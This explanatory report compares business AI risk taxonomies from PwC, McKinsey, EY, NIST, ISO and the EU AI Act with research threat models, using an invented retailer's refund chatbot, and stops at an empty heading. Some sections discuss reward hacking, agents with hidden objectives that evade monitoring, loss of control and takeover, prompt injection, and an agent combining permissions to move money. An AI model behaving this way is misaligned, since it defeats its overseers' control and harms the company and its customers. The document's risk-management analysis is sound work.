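# AI risk taxonomies in business and how they compare with research threat models

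## What a risk taxonomy is for and how a company uses one

A risk taxonomy is a fixed set of categories that an organisation uses to sort the things that could go wrong. Companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) can choose from several. The consultancy PwC offers one with six headings, from performance to societal risk, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish their own frameworks. Researchers who study the dangers of AI tend to work instead with threat models, which describe how a harm comes about, including its cause, the path it takes, the capabilities involved and the outcome. A manager deciding whether to buy a chatbot will usually encounter only the taxonomy.

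A taxonomy alone isn't enough to decide what to do about risks. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) divides risk assessment into identification, or finding the sources of harm, and analysis, or estimating how likely and how severe the harm is. Taxonomies are used for identification, when someone goes through the headings and asks what could go wrong under each one. The headings are also useful later, when a company merges its departments' lists and wants to compare risks of the same kind.

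### From a list to a decision

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a NIST report by Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), sets out the usual cycle in six steps: establish the context, identify the risks, analyse them, rank them, respond to them, and monitor them. The report was written for computer security, but little in the steps is specific to it, and NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) recommends managing AI risks within the same company-wide process. An invented online retailer whose customer-service chatbot can issue refunds can illustrate the cycle.

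The retailer first has to know what AI it uses. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) includes an inventory of AI systems among its basic outcomes. Compiling one is harder than it sounds, because employees sign up for tools on their own and updates add AI features to software the company already owns. For each use, the retailer notes the purpose, the supplier and the people affected. NIST expects this groundwork to support a first decision on whether to go ahead, so the retailer may drop some uses before scoring their risks.

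Staff then check each remaining use against the headings. Under "performance" somebody writes "chatbot gives wrong answers", which is true but too vague to be much use. Quinn and colleagues object to entries such as "I'm worried about floods" because nobody can analyse them. They want cause and effect: a hurricane causes a storm surge, the surge floods the data centre and damages the servers, and the company loses revenue. A usable entry therefore has a source of risk (the thing or condition that could cause trouble), an event (what happens) and a harm (the damage that follows). In the retailer's case, the source is a chatbot that is authorised to pay out money and has an old copy of the returns policy. The event is that it approves refunds the company no longer offers, and the harm is the lost money.

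The entry goes into a risk register, the working list in which each risk has an owner, a score and a planned response. Likelihood is the probability that the event happens within a set period, here a year. Impact is the size of the consequences if it does. With invented figures, and most of the fields that Quinn and colleagues recommend, the retailer's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
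|---|---|
| Description | Chatbot works from an old returns policy and approves refunds no longer on offer |
| Category | Performance |
| Likelihood | 10% a year |
| Impact | $200,000 |
| Exposure | $20,000 a year |
| Response | Mitigate: staff approve refunds above $100; weekly check of the policy file |
| Cost of response | $5,000 a year |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Status | Open |

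The exposure figure is an expected loss:

expected loss = probability of the event × total loss if it happens

Here that is 0.10 × $200,000 = $20,000. The total should include secondary losses, such as customers who leave afterwards. Quinn and colleagues warn that a company that omits these losses will choose and rank its responses badly.

The retailer can accept the risk, transfer part of it (through insurance, for example, though no insurer can take over the loss of customers' trust), mitigate it, or avoid it by removing the chatbot's power to refund. Mitigation means adding a safeguard, a measure that prevents, detects or limits a risk. Auditors call this a "control", which can be confused with control over the AI system itself. Suppose the safeguards in the table cut the likelihood to 2%. The remaining risk, which practitioners call residual risk, is then 0.02 × $200,000 = $4,000 a year,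 and the retailer has spent $5,000 to remove $16,000 of expected loss. Whether $4,000 is acceptable depends on the company's risk tolerance, which its senior managers are supposed to have set beforehand. The safeguard may also create a new risk, such as slow refunds that annoy customers, which needs its own entry.

The risk's owner is accountable for all this, but it is easy to skip naming one. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, contrasts banks, where one person is responsible for each type of risk, with the AI industry, where naming such owners was not yet standard.

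The last step is review. Quinn and colleagues recommend monitoring risks continually and checking each year which entries to archive and which archived risks have returned. But the AI Frontiers commentary points out that a new model can make earlier risk calculations obsolete within months, so a supplier's model update is probably a better trigger for review than a yearly schedule.

### How a grid can bury a severe risk

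Most companies cannot justify a specific probability for most of the risks they list, so they use a grid. Likelihood runs along one side and impact along the other, often in five steps each, and the cell where they meet gives the rating. A common version numbers the steps from 1 to 5 and multiplies the likelihood score by the impact score.

Suppose the retailer's impact scale rises tenfold at each step, so that 2 covers losses from $10,000 to $100,000 and 5 covers everything above $10 million. On the likelihood scale, 1 means below 5% a year and 5 means above 80%. Two risks come up for scoring:

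| Risk | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss | Grid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot misquotes delivery dates; company pays small compensations | 90% | $50,000 | $45,000 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Chatbot leaks the whole customer database | 1% | $50 million | $500,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

The leak has eleven times the expected loss but half the score, because each step up the impact scale multiplies the loss by ten and adds only one to the impact rating. The top band also has no ceiling, so a $5 billion loss would still get an impact rating of 5.

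A company can fix some of this by stretching the impact scale, or by sending every entry in the top impact band to the board regardless of likelihood. Quinn and colleagues prefer numerical methods where the data allow them. One method they show keeps rare large losses in view by plotting the chance of losing at least a certain sum in a year. Their made-up organisation, for example, has roughly a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more. Expected loss is an average, so it doesn't distinguish a 1% chance of a loss that bankrupts the company from a steady yearly cost one hundredth the size.

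Scoring a risk is harder when nobody knows its likelihood, which is common for new kinds of AI failure. NIST cautions that an AI risk that cannot be measured is not necessarily low or high. But a grid has no cell for "unknown", so people may be tempted to put an event that has never happened in the lowest row. Some companies also set a minimum exposure for the register, which Quinn and colleagues allow, and a rare but severe risk with a low score can then be left off the list. In a companion report, *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) let risk managers leave out a meteorite hitting the data centre but tell them not to dismiss threats too early, since a risk that nobody identifies at the start is not analysed later. NIST also says that, regardless of the score, AI development and deployment should stop where catastrophic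 risks are present, until people can manage those risks.

### Who can act on which risk

The retailer is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or products. It did not train the model behind its chatbot; the company that did is the developer. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction in its definitions, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, but calls the developer the "provider". That term is slightly broader, because it also covers a company that has someone else build a system and then markets it under its own name.

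The split matters for the register because developers and the retailer control different parts of the same risk. Leone de Castris's post for the Alan Turing Institute, *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, separates sources of risk in the technical layer (data, model, hardware and other software) from those in the application layer (how much autonomy the system has, who oversees it, how changeable its surroundings are and whom it affects). Developers control most of the technical layer. They choose the training data, test the model before release and decide how strongly it resists a customer's attempts to persuade it to give a refund. The retailer can't do these things, but it can choose a different model, cap refunds, keep the policy file current, have a person oversee the chatbot, keep a phone line open in case it fails, or switch it off. So when the source of a risk in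 the register lies in training, the risk's owner at the retailer can reduce its likelihood or harm but has to leave the source to the developer.

Developers and deployers also each have an incomplete view of the risks. NIST observes that developers often do not know how customers will use a system, that deployers may not notice that their use carries risks the developer never considered, and that developers may not disclose how they measured risk. EU law tries to close part of this gap for "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, manage the input data, keep logs for at least six months, and inform the provider and the authorities of risks and incidents. These duties are not yet in force. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the starting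 date as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I.

### What a threat model adds to a category

Ordinary computer security has long used threat models, which can describe specific ways a listed risk could happen. For example, a taxonomy might list "someone or something alters the payments database" under the heading "security". Quinn, Ivy and colleagues give a sample threat analysis in which each line names a source, a motivation, an action and the asset affected, and two of its lines fit this entry. In one, an insider deliberately diverts payments for personal gain through a privilege escalation attack, which means obtaining access rights that the person's account should not have. In the other, a software defect corrupts the transaction records.

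Both lines have the same asset and the same action, modification. But the insider has to log in with an ordinary account, then find a flaw that raises its permissions, change the payee details, and avoid notice until the money has moved. The company can put a safeguard at each step, such as patching the flaw, requiring a second person to approve changes of payee, or setting an alarm on unusual permission changes. These safeguards would do little about the defect, which calls for testing and good backups. Likelihood also has to be estimated differently, because how often a defect occurs depends on the quality of the code, while an attack depends on what the insider wants and can do. An insider who meets one safeguard may also look for a way around it.

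A company that has only a broad risk heading can tick it off after buying backups. Threat models have the opposite fault of being too narrow, because each covers only a path that somebody has already thought of, while a broad heading leaves room for others.

### Two definitions of risk

The frameworks define risk differently, and Leone de Castris finds two approaches. In the organisational approach, which ISO uses in its general risk management standard and its AI standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on the organisation's objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. In the product safety approach, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, where harm means damage to health, property or the environment, or interference with people's fundamental rights. The AI Act uses this approach, as does ISO's guide for writing safety standards. Leone de Castris places NIST under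 the organisational approach, which seems only partly right, because NIST's definition combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, including harm to individuals, communities, society and the planet.

The difference matters in practice when the retailer's chatbot makes the opposite mistake and refuses refunds that customers are owed. Under the harm definition, the company lists this risk at once and scores it by what customers lose. Under the organisational definition, the company lists it only if customers complain, sue or leave in numbers that threaten its plans. If few of them notice, the error saves the company money and, on a strict reading, would count as an upside.

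A company can narrow the gap by writing fair treatment of customers into its objectives. The law also narrows it by making some harms to other people harmful to the company too. Leone de Castris gives the example of unlawful processing of personal data, which violates people's privacy and exposes the company to legal and reputational damage. The remaining harms are legal or fall on people who have no way to make the company compensate them. Leone de Castris mentions a system that works well and makes money while some users become addicted to it. The AI Frontiers commentary gives a far more extreme example, in which a terrorist builds a bioweapon with the help of an AI system and society, rather than the developer, bears the harm.

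Even a department that lists harms to outsiders will usually have to restate them as risks to the organisation before the board sees them. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guideline, describes how technology risk registers feed the enterprise risk profile, the short ranked list executives use to allocate money. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), explains that risks should reach executives in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with the organisation's other risks. A hospital or a public agency can probably fit harm to people under "mission". A retailer's board is likely to see only a very small number for a harm that costs the company nothing.

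## How consultancies sort AI risks

A company without its own AI risk categories can take them from a consultancy. The large firms publish free lists, often on the same pages that advertise their risk management services. PwC's list has six categories, ranging from ordinary software errors to autonomous weapons and AI that goes "rogue".

### PwC's six categories

An undated version of the list appears on PwC's websites in more than one country. *Responsible AI* (2021), a page from PwC Malaysia, has a revised version dated 2 July 2021.

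| Category | Undated list | July 2021 list |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Errors; bias; opaqueness; unstable performance; no feedback process | Errors; bias and discrimination; opaqueness and lack of interpretability; unstable performance |
| Security | Cyber intrusion; privacy; open-source software; adversarial attacks | Adversarial attacks; cyber intrusion and privacy; open-source software |
| Control | AI going "rogue"; inability to control malevolent AI | Too little human agency; detection of rogue AI and unintended effects; unclear accountability |
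| Economic | Job displacement; concentration of power in one or a few companies; liability | Job displacement; greater inequality; concentration of power in one or a few companies |
| Societal | Spread of autonomous weapons; "intelligence divide" | Misinformation and manipulation; "intelligence divide"; surveillance and warfare |
| Ethical (2021: Enterprise) | Values misalignment | Reputation; financial performance; legal and compliance; discrimination; values misalignment |

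Adversarial attacks are inputs designed to make a model fail. PwC doesn't explain the "intelligence divide", which presumably means a gap between people who have good AI and people who don't.

Under the ethical, economic and societal headings, harm can come from a system that works exactly as its designers intended. For example, a scheduling program that lets a company dismiss half its planners has no technical fault to fix. These three categories can be grouped as "beneficial-AI risk", meaning the risk that a system works as designed but does not serve people. PwC, McKinsey and EY do not use this phrase as a heading, and no other published scheme appears to. The term fits PwC's list imperfectly because PwC puts liability under "economic", and a company often becomes liable because its system malfunctioned.

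### What PwC means by "rogue" AI and misaligned values

Two items on the undated list correspond to problems researchers study at length. AI going "rogue", listed under control risks, suggests loss of control, in which a system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. Values misalignment, listed under ethical risks, suggests a system whose aims differ from what people want. To enter either in a risk register, a manager also needs to know what the event is, how likely it is and what to do about it.

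PwC's one sentence on the control category recommends organisation-wide oversight with clearly identified risks and controls, as for any other technology, so the advice isn't specific to AI. Its sentence on the ethical category is more informative because it locates the problem in the objective. It says that designers build AI with specific objectives, which may compete with the values of the organisation and society. PwC gives no example, though, and no way to check whether a particular objective conflicts with those values. The same page presents a toolkit with five dimensions (governance, explainability, fairness, robustness and security, and ethics and regulation) but doesn't match them to the listed risks.

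Other PwC documents use "rogue" more concretely, though not consistently. In *Responsible AI*, a 2017 paper from PwC UK, a "rogue" component is a faulty one, which the company should be able to correct or shut down without taking the whole platform offline. The paper's suggested safeguards include a maximum transaction value for a trading algorithm and a "behaviour inhibitor" that could override a chatbot about to break a regulation. PwC's *How do you win the game of AI telephone?* (2025) uses the heading "Going rogue" for the case of an airline chatbot that wrongly promised a customer a retroactive bereavement fare. But PwC concludes that the chatbot did what the airline had asked of it, and that its designers were at fault for not adding guardrails.

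The control category also covers misuse by people. *With AI's great power comes great responsibility* (2019), from PwC's Indian firm, describes in its passage on "controlling AI" how fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice and stole more than €200,000. A transaction limit on the company's own algorithm would not stop a phone call from a cloned voice, so staff would need a rule such as calling back on a known number. A company that lists only "rogue AI" in its risk register hasn't yet decided which of these events it is preparing for. None of them involves a system that works against its operators, which is what "malevolent AI" seems to mean.

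The Indian paper also comes closest to measuring a risk. PwC surveyed nearly 1,000 executives and other decision makers in 2019 and asked how confident they were that they could detect and shut down a malfunctioning AI system. Globally, 65% were not confident, compared with 81% in India. The figures show how prepared managers felt, but they don't help estimate how often systems malfunction or whether a shutdown would work.

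### How the list changed

PwC is a network of legally separate national firms, so its versions overlap and don't form a sequence. The Australian site shows the undated list beside a link to PwC's *A practical guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2019). That guide is organised around the toolkit's five dimensions and doesn't contain the six categories, though it mentions risks in passing, from biased decisions to "mass annihilation by autonomous weapons". The six categories do appear in the Indian paper of October 2019, which sorts them into business-level and national-level risks, so the undated list probably comes from around that time.

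The 2021 revision made the control category easier to act on. It dropped malevolent AI and treated "rogue" AI as something to detect. It also added human agency and accountability, which depend largely on how a company organises its people. A retailer can appoint somebody to answer for its chatbot, but it is hard to see what it could do about "malevolent AI". The revision also moved the category further from loss of control, because a company can have a clearly accountable manager for a system that nobody can stop.

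PwC also moved values misalignment from its own heading to the new "enterprise" category, alongside reputation and financial performance. It adds that all the categories are also ethical ones. But a reader could easily take "values misalignment" to mean a conflict between the AI system and the company's values, and overlook cases in which other people object to something the company accepts.

PwC's *Driving trust and security in AI*, which the Indian firm published in August 2025, has three levels:

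| Level | Risks |
|---|---|
| AI system | Bias and discrimination; security; performance; lack of accountability; opaqueness and misinformation; control |
| Enterprise | Financial performance; reputation; legal and compliance |
| Nation, country or world | Societal; economic; AI takeover |

PwC doesn't define "AI takeover" or explain how it differs from the control risk at system level. It may intend companies to deal with control and governments to deal with takeover. That division makes some sense, because no retailer can prevent a takeover by itself. But a takeover would presumably begin with particular systems, using access that particular organisations had given them, so some safeguards belong at the system level. Values misalignment has no heading at any level, although PwC still asks clients in its introductory text whether their algorithms' decisions align with their values.

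PwC has a narrower scheme for generative AI. *Managing the risks of generative AI*, a 2023 playbook from PwC Australia, has four headings. Data risks include poor training data and use of data without permission. Model and bias risks are breaches of ethical principles during development that lead to discriminatory or unfair outputs. Prompt or input risks come from unsophisticated questions that produce misleading answers. User risks come from people who pass on false output as fact. PwC's *Bridging policy and practice* (2026) repeats the four headings.

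These headings cover things staff can inspect, such as the training data or a user's question. The playbook's introduction quotes a warning that AI could pose "profound risks to society and humanity", but such risks don't clearly fit under any of the four headings. Neither does a model that pursues an aim its developers didn't intend. The American firm's list has the same gap. *Good governance for AI*, by Kosar, Sen and Golbin, describes the list as covering models, data, systems and infrastructure, users, legal compliance, and effects on existing workflows.

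### McKinsey's grid and life-cycle map

One kind of risk can require different work in different parts of a company. McKinsey's 2021 article *Getting to know—and manage—your biggest AI risks* therefore sorts risks in a grid. The rows are six types of risk: privacy, security, fairness, transparency and explainability, safety and performance, and third-party risks. The columns are six business contexts: data, model selection and training, deployment and infrastructure, contracts and insurance, legal and regulatory, and organisation and culture. Staff go through the 36 cells and ask what could go wrong in each one.

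In the fairness row, staff at the retailer with the refund chatbot would ask under "data" whether past refund decisions treated some groups of customers worse. Under "contracts and insurance", they would ask whether the supplier has promised to test for bias, and under "organisation and culture", whether call-centre staff know how to report a suspicious pattern. Staff working from a plain list with "bias" on it might have asked only about data. McKinsey also recommends checking databases of past AI incidents and rewarding staff who find less obvious risks.

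McKinsey's *Where AI risks arise and how to control for them* uses an older scheme that assigns 15 risks to five stages of a system's life. It gives an example and at least one safeguard for each risk. The table shows one example per stage.

| Stage | Risks | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptualisation | Potentially unethical uses; insufficient learning feedback loop | Marketing model manipulates public opinion | Company-wide definition of approved uses |
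| Data management | Incomplete or inaccurate data; unsecured protected data; other regulatory non-compliance | Mislabelled medical scans feed an automated diagnosis | Minimum data-quality requirements |
| Model development | Non-representative data; biased outcomes; instability or degradation | Recruiting model learns only from one university's applicants | Guidelines for choosing training data |
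| Implementation | Implementation errors; poor technology design; insufficient training and skills | Wrong measurement units lead to a wrong dose of medicine | Pilot before launch |
| Use and decision-making | Technology malfunction; slow response to performance problems; cybersecurity threats; failure at the human–machine interface | Loan officer lets a wrong credit decision stand | Tracking of errors and overrides |

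This is much closer to a threat model than PwC's list is. The entry on medicine doses, for instance, gives a cause and a harm, and a developer can see where a test would keep the cause from leading to the harm.

Neither McKinsey scheme has a heading for AI that people cannot direct or stop. The nearest entry concerns the loan officer, who could overrule the system but fails to. "Potentially unethical uses" covers bad purposes, not good purposes that somebody has expressed badly. Some of the other omissions are deliberate. McKinsey Quarterly's *Confronting the risks of artificial intelligence*, the article that accompanies the map, covers only direct consequences of building or misusing AI. It acknowledges widespread job losses and the decline of professional skills but treats both as outside its scope.

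### Newer schemes for AI agents

Several firms have written separate risk lists for AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools over many steps. EY's *How to control the three unique categories of agentic AI risk* (2026) lists three categories: lack of human oversight and accountability; goal misalignment, in which an agent has the wrong goal; and amplification errors, in which one agent's mistake spreads to others.

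EY defines goal misalignment as an agent pursuing the wrong objectives. Its clearest example is reward hacking, where a system exploits a loophole in the way people score it. Suppose a company scores a fraud detector by its detection rate:

detection rate = fraudulent transactions flagged ÷ all fraudulent transactions

If the detector flags every transaction, it catches every fraud and scores 100%, but it is useless to the staff who have to check the flags. The company could fix this particular loophole by counting false alarms too.

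EY's category also includes problems that have less in common. In one, a company uses an AI purchasing agent to evaluate suppliers without checking whether the agent's training still suits the task. In another, staff rely on rigid automated decisions when circumstances have changed. People make the mistake in both cases, and better procedures would help. EY also lists systems that pursue hidden objectives, which is a much harder problem.

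EY's safeguards suit some of these risks better than others. EY recommends limiting an agent's access before it acts, monitoring whether its behavior stays within normal ranges, and having trained staff who can pause it or shut it down. Monitoring would quickly expose the fraud detector because the number of flags would jump. It would be less reliable against an agent that has a hidden objective but behaves normally most of the time. EY recommends a specific analysis for reward hacking but none for hidden objectives.

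Other firms divide the subject differently. PwC's *Unlocking value with AI agents* (2025) covers leaks of sensitive data, staff who rely too much on automation, and temporary fixes that become permanent. It has no heading for an agent's goals. However, one of its safeguards, human approval of ticket refunds above $200, would limit the damage whatever the cause. *Agentic AI governance*, from the accounting and advisory firm Forvis Mazars, lists "loss of control" under "authority", the first of its five risk areas, and describes agents that take irreversible actions or combine tasks in unintended ways.

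KPMG's *Deploying trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out a procedure for companies. They start with the principles, or "pillars", of KPMG's framework, identify the risk categories relevant to their system, and then choose safeguards. They also consider whether the system comes from a third party and whether it draws on their own data. The retailer, which buys its chatbot, would probably choose different safeguards from a bank that builds one.

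### What shapes the lists

One influence on how consultancies sort AI risks is what they sell. PwC's current services page, *Responsible AI*, lists an "AI risk taxonomy" among the things PwC can help a client build, along with testing, training and audit. Deloitte sells an AI risk and governance programme, promising "audit-ready evidence" and faster adoption. Firms that sell these services have a reason to favour risks their own staff can assess and reduce within a project. This can't be the whole explanation, because PwC also lists AI takeover and autonomous weapons without advertising a remedy for either. But it may help explain why bias and security come with pages of recommended actions while takeover is mentioned in only two words.

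Legal exposure also matters, and McKinsey is open about it. The firm recommends ranking AI risks with the help of the Hand formula, a test from US negligence law. A company is liable if it skips a precaution whose cost is lower than the expected harm:

cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of loss

McKinsey gives the invented example of a company that makes self-driving trucks, which may hit migrating herds. The company expects 20 accidents a year, five of which would kill people. The fatal accidents would cost $4 million each and the other 15 would cost $100,000 each, for a total of $21.5 million. Data and a model to avoid the herds would cost about $10 million, less than half that total, so the company should pay for them.

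The calculation is close to the expected loss in a risk register, but it includes the deaths of other road users, which a company that considers only its own repair bills might leave out. A driver who loses a job to the same trucks would usually have no legal claim, so the job loss adds nothing to the total. McKinsey's grid also has no row for job losses.

The clients' own departments probably have the most direct influence. PwC's 2023 playbook has chapters for the heads of information security, data and privacy, compliance, legal affairs, internal audit and finance. *Demystifying AI Data Risk* (2024), a set of slides by Bouta and Cline of PwC and Ray of the data company BigID, describes a questionnaire of 8 to 12 questions that rates each proposed use of AI and sends it to existing reviewers. For example, personal data triggers a privacy assessment, and an outside supplier triggers a third-party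 review. In the slides' sample case, a customer-facing assistant that makes automated decisions and handles personal data is high risk, so the chief risk executive has to approve it.

One advantage of building lists this way is that each heading has an owner who can act. PwC's playbook gives the example of a medical chatbot that a healthcare provider wants to train on patient records. The data chief checks whether some age groups dominate the records, the privacy chief tells users what the provider will keep, and the lawyers negotiate terms that keep patient data out of the supplier's public model. A provider working only from a paper on loss of control would not know who should do these tasks. McKinsey Quarterly describes a similar benefit at an unnamed European bank, where managers from several departments ranked the bank's AI risks together. Biased or poor product recommendations came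 unexpectedly near the top, so the bank had staff review certain recommendations before customers saw them. This is McKinsey's own account of one bank, but it shows how a list can lead to a decision.

The drawback is that new risks have to fit into old departments. Deloitte finds that most banks add AI to their existing categories of operational risk instead of creating a new one. It also finds that two AI problems fit poorly into the standard top-level categories from ORX, an association of financial firms. One is hallucination, when a model states something false as fact. The other is prompt injection, when a model follows instructions that somebody has planted in text it reads. Deloitte points to a partial solution, in which banks keep the old categories and flag each AI-related incident so that they can find it later.

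A flag won't help if no department sees the incident. Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, point out that agents work across several software platforms, while each platform's safeguards cover only that platform. A sequence of actions can do harm even when each action is properly authorised. At the retailer, an agent might have permission to change a customer's bank details in one system and to issue refunds in another. The head of data could approve the changes to bank details and the head of customer service the refunds, without either noticing that the two permissions together let the agent send money to any account.

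## How standards bodies and regulators sort AI risks

Companies can ignore a consultancy's list, but they have less choice about some public frameworks, because a law may apply to them or a customer may ask for a certificate. Public frameworks also vary more than the consultancies' lists do, and several don't sort risks at all. NIST's main framework sorts tasks and desirable qualities, one ISO standard sets out what an organisation must do, and the EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI.

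### NIST's functions and characteristics

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use. The framework divides the work into four stages, which it calls functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Every risk passes through all four. "Govern" applies across the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to a particular system. At the retailer with the refund chatbot, senior managers would decide who answers for the chatbot and how much loss they will tolerate (govern). Staff would work out whom its mistakes affect (map), test how often it approves the wrong refunds (measure), and decide which problems to fix first (manage).

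The closest thing to a taxonomy in the framework is a list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST looks for these qualities in a system:

- validity and reliability: it gives correct results, and does so consistently
- safety: it doesn't endanger people, property or the environment
- security and resilience: it withstands attacks and recovers from failures
- accountability and transparency: someone answers for it, and people can find out about it
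- explainability and interpretability: people can understand how it reached a result and what the result means
- privacy: it protects personal information
- fairness: the people who build and run it keep harmful bias in check

A company can turn each characteristic into a risk by supposing that the system lacks it. The risks in PwC's performance category then fall under three characteristics (validity, explainability and fairness), and those in its security category fall under two (security and privacy). PwC's control category has no direct counterpart. A system that nobody can stop would presumably fail on safety, but no heading on the list would lead a team to consider that case. The list also omits economic harm, since a scheduling program could have all seven characteristics and still put half the planners out of work.

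### Twelve risks of generative AI

NIST did publish a list of risks in July 2024, for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* and numbered AI 600-1, defines twelve:

| Risk | What it covers | Group |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Misuse |
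| Confabulation | Confident false statements, commonly called hallucinations | Malfunction |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime | Malfunction |
| Data privacy | Leaks or unauthorised use of personal data; identifying people in anonymised data | All three |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the heavy computing that models need | Ecosystem |
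| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination; worse results for some groups or languages; outputs that are too alike | Malfunction |
| Human-AI configuration | Relying on a system too much, distrusting it without reason, or becoming attached to it | Misuse |
| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction; large disinformation campaigns | Misuse |
| Information security | Easier hacking; new openings for attacks on models and their data | Misuse |
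| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works; exposure of trade secrets | Ecosystem |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material; intimate images of adults without their consent | Misuse |
| Value chain and component integration | Parts or data from suppliers that nobody has vetted or can trace | Malfunction |

The groups come from a footnote in which NIST suggests one way to sort the twelve risks further. They don't always fit well. For instance, an employee who trusts a chatbot too much falls under "misuse" despite meaning no harm.

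NIST names some risks after their outcome and others after their source or the thing at stake, so the headings overlap. Suppose a retailer's chatbot contains a component made by a supplier's supplier, and that component leaks customers' addresses. The leak belongs under value chain, information security and data privacy. If three departments each enter it in the risk register, the retailer counts one loss three times. One fix is to give each entry a single main category and tag it with any others that apply.

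NIST's list has no entry for loss of control. NIST included only risks that already had evidence in mid-2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. This keeps the list practical but also means it goes out of date quickly. The CBRN entry, for example, cites research in which language models gave little more help with biological attacks than a search engine did, and NIST limits that finding to the models of the time.

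The profile's advice is also uneven. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts more than 200 suggested actions. Most of them concern the four subjects NIST's working group concentrated on: governance, tracing where content comes from, testing before release, and disclosing incidents. A company worried about environmental impacts will probably find less advice than one worried about testing.

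### ISO's two standards

ISO publishes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their 2023 guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, adapts ISO's general risk management standard to AI. It separates two lists that most taxonomies mix. The first contains objectives that an organisation may want to achieve or protect: accountability, AI expertise, good training and test data, environmental impact, fairness, maintainability, privacy, robustness, safety, security, and transparency and explainability. The second contains sources of risk: a complex environment, lack of transparency and explainability, the level of automation, machine learning itself, hardware problems, life-cycle problems, and immature technology.

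Staff can pair one risk source with each objective in turn. At the retailer, pairing "level of automation" with "fairness" might lead someone to notice that nobody reviews the chatbot's refusals, so an unfair pattern could continue for months. Pairing it with "security" could show them that a fraudster has to fool only the chatbot. This gives staff part of a threat model, though they still have to work out the steps between the source and the harm. "Level of automation" is also the nearest heading to loss of control, but the two differ because a highly automated system, such as a lift, can still be one that anyone can stop.

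ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. Dhiman describes 38 safeguards grouped under nine objectives, and a repeating cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. The organisation must assess its risks and, where a system could seriously affect people, its impact on them. An accredited outside body can certify the organisation, typically for three years with yearly audits.

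Under the standard, the organisation, its contracts or the law determine which uses are unacceptable or high-risk. A certificate therefore shows the retailer that its chatbot supplier has a working process for managing AI, but it is much weaker evidence that the chatbot applies the returns policy correctly.

### The EU AI Act's levels of risk

The AI Act sorts systems mainly by their intended purpose and bans some practices outright. The next tier, high-risk systems, includes safety components of products that EU law already regulates (Annex I) and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and migration (Annex III). Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, govern training data, keep technical documentation, design for human oversight, and meet accuracy and cybersecurity standards. Limited-risk systems have only transparency duties, and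 minimal-risk systems have almost none. The largest fines reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The retailer's chatbot would normally be limited-risk, so customers need to know they are dealing with a machine. If the retailer used a similar model to rank job applicants, that system would be high-risk. The chatbot's tier doesn't depend on its access, so a chatbot that can send money to any bank account is in the same tier as one that only gives out opening hours.

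Dhiman reports a large literature objecting that fixed lists can misjudge how much harm a system does in practice. But with a fixed list, a company can find its tier without estimating probabilities, and it can't escape the high-risk duties by making an optimistic estimate.

### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

A general-purpose model can write code, answer customers or summarise medical notes, so it can't be classified by a single purpose. The EU AI Act covers such models separately and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", which it ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

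Providers can meet these duties by following the EU's Code of Practice. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, lists four risks that the Code requires them always to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence, meaning help with attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation

Providers must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they write scenarios of how each risk they find could arise in the real world. These scenarios make the Code more similar to researchers' threat models than NIST's twelve headings are. If a provider judges a risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

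The Code also requires forecasting, which an ordinary risk register does not. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* has providers define tiers for systemic risks and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. A provider that expects to cross a tier in six months can start building the safeguards now, a warning it would not get from a register entry scored on this year's likelihood.

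The voluntary Code commits only the companies that sign it, while the Act's duties apply to every provider of a model with systemic risk. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that these duties applied to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models if the European Commission left it unchanged.

The retailer is not one of these companies. EU regulation names loss of control as a risk but makes the developer responsible for assessing it. Under the Code, developers should consider the other software their model may become part of, as far as they can reasonably foresee it, but this is unlikely to cover the particular mix of permissions the retailer gives its agent.

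### China and Singapore

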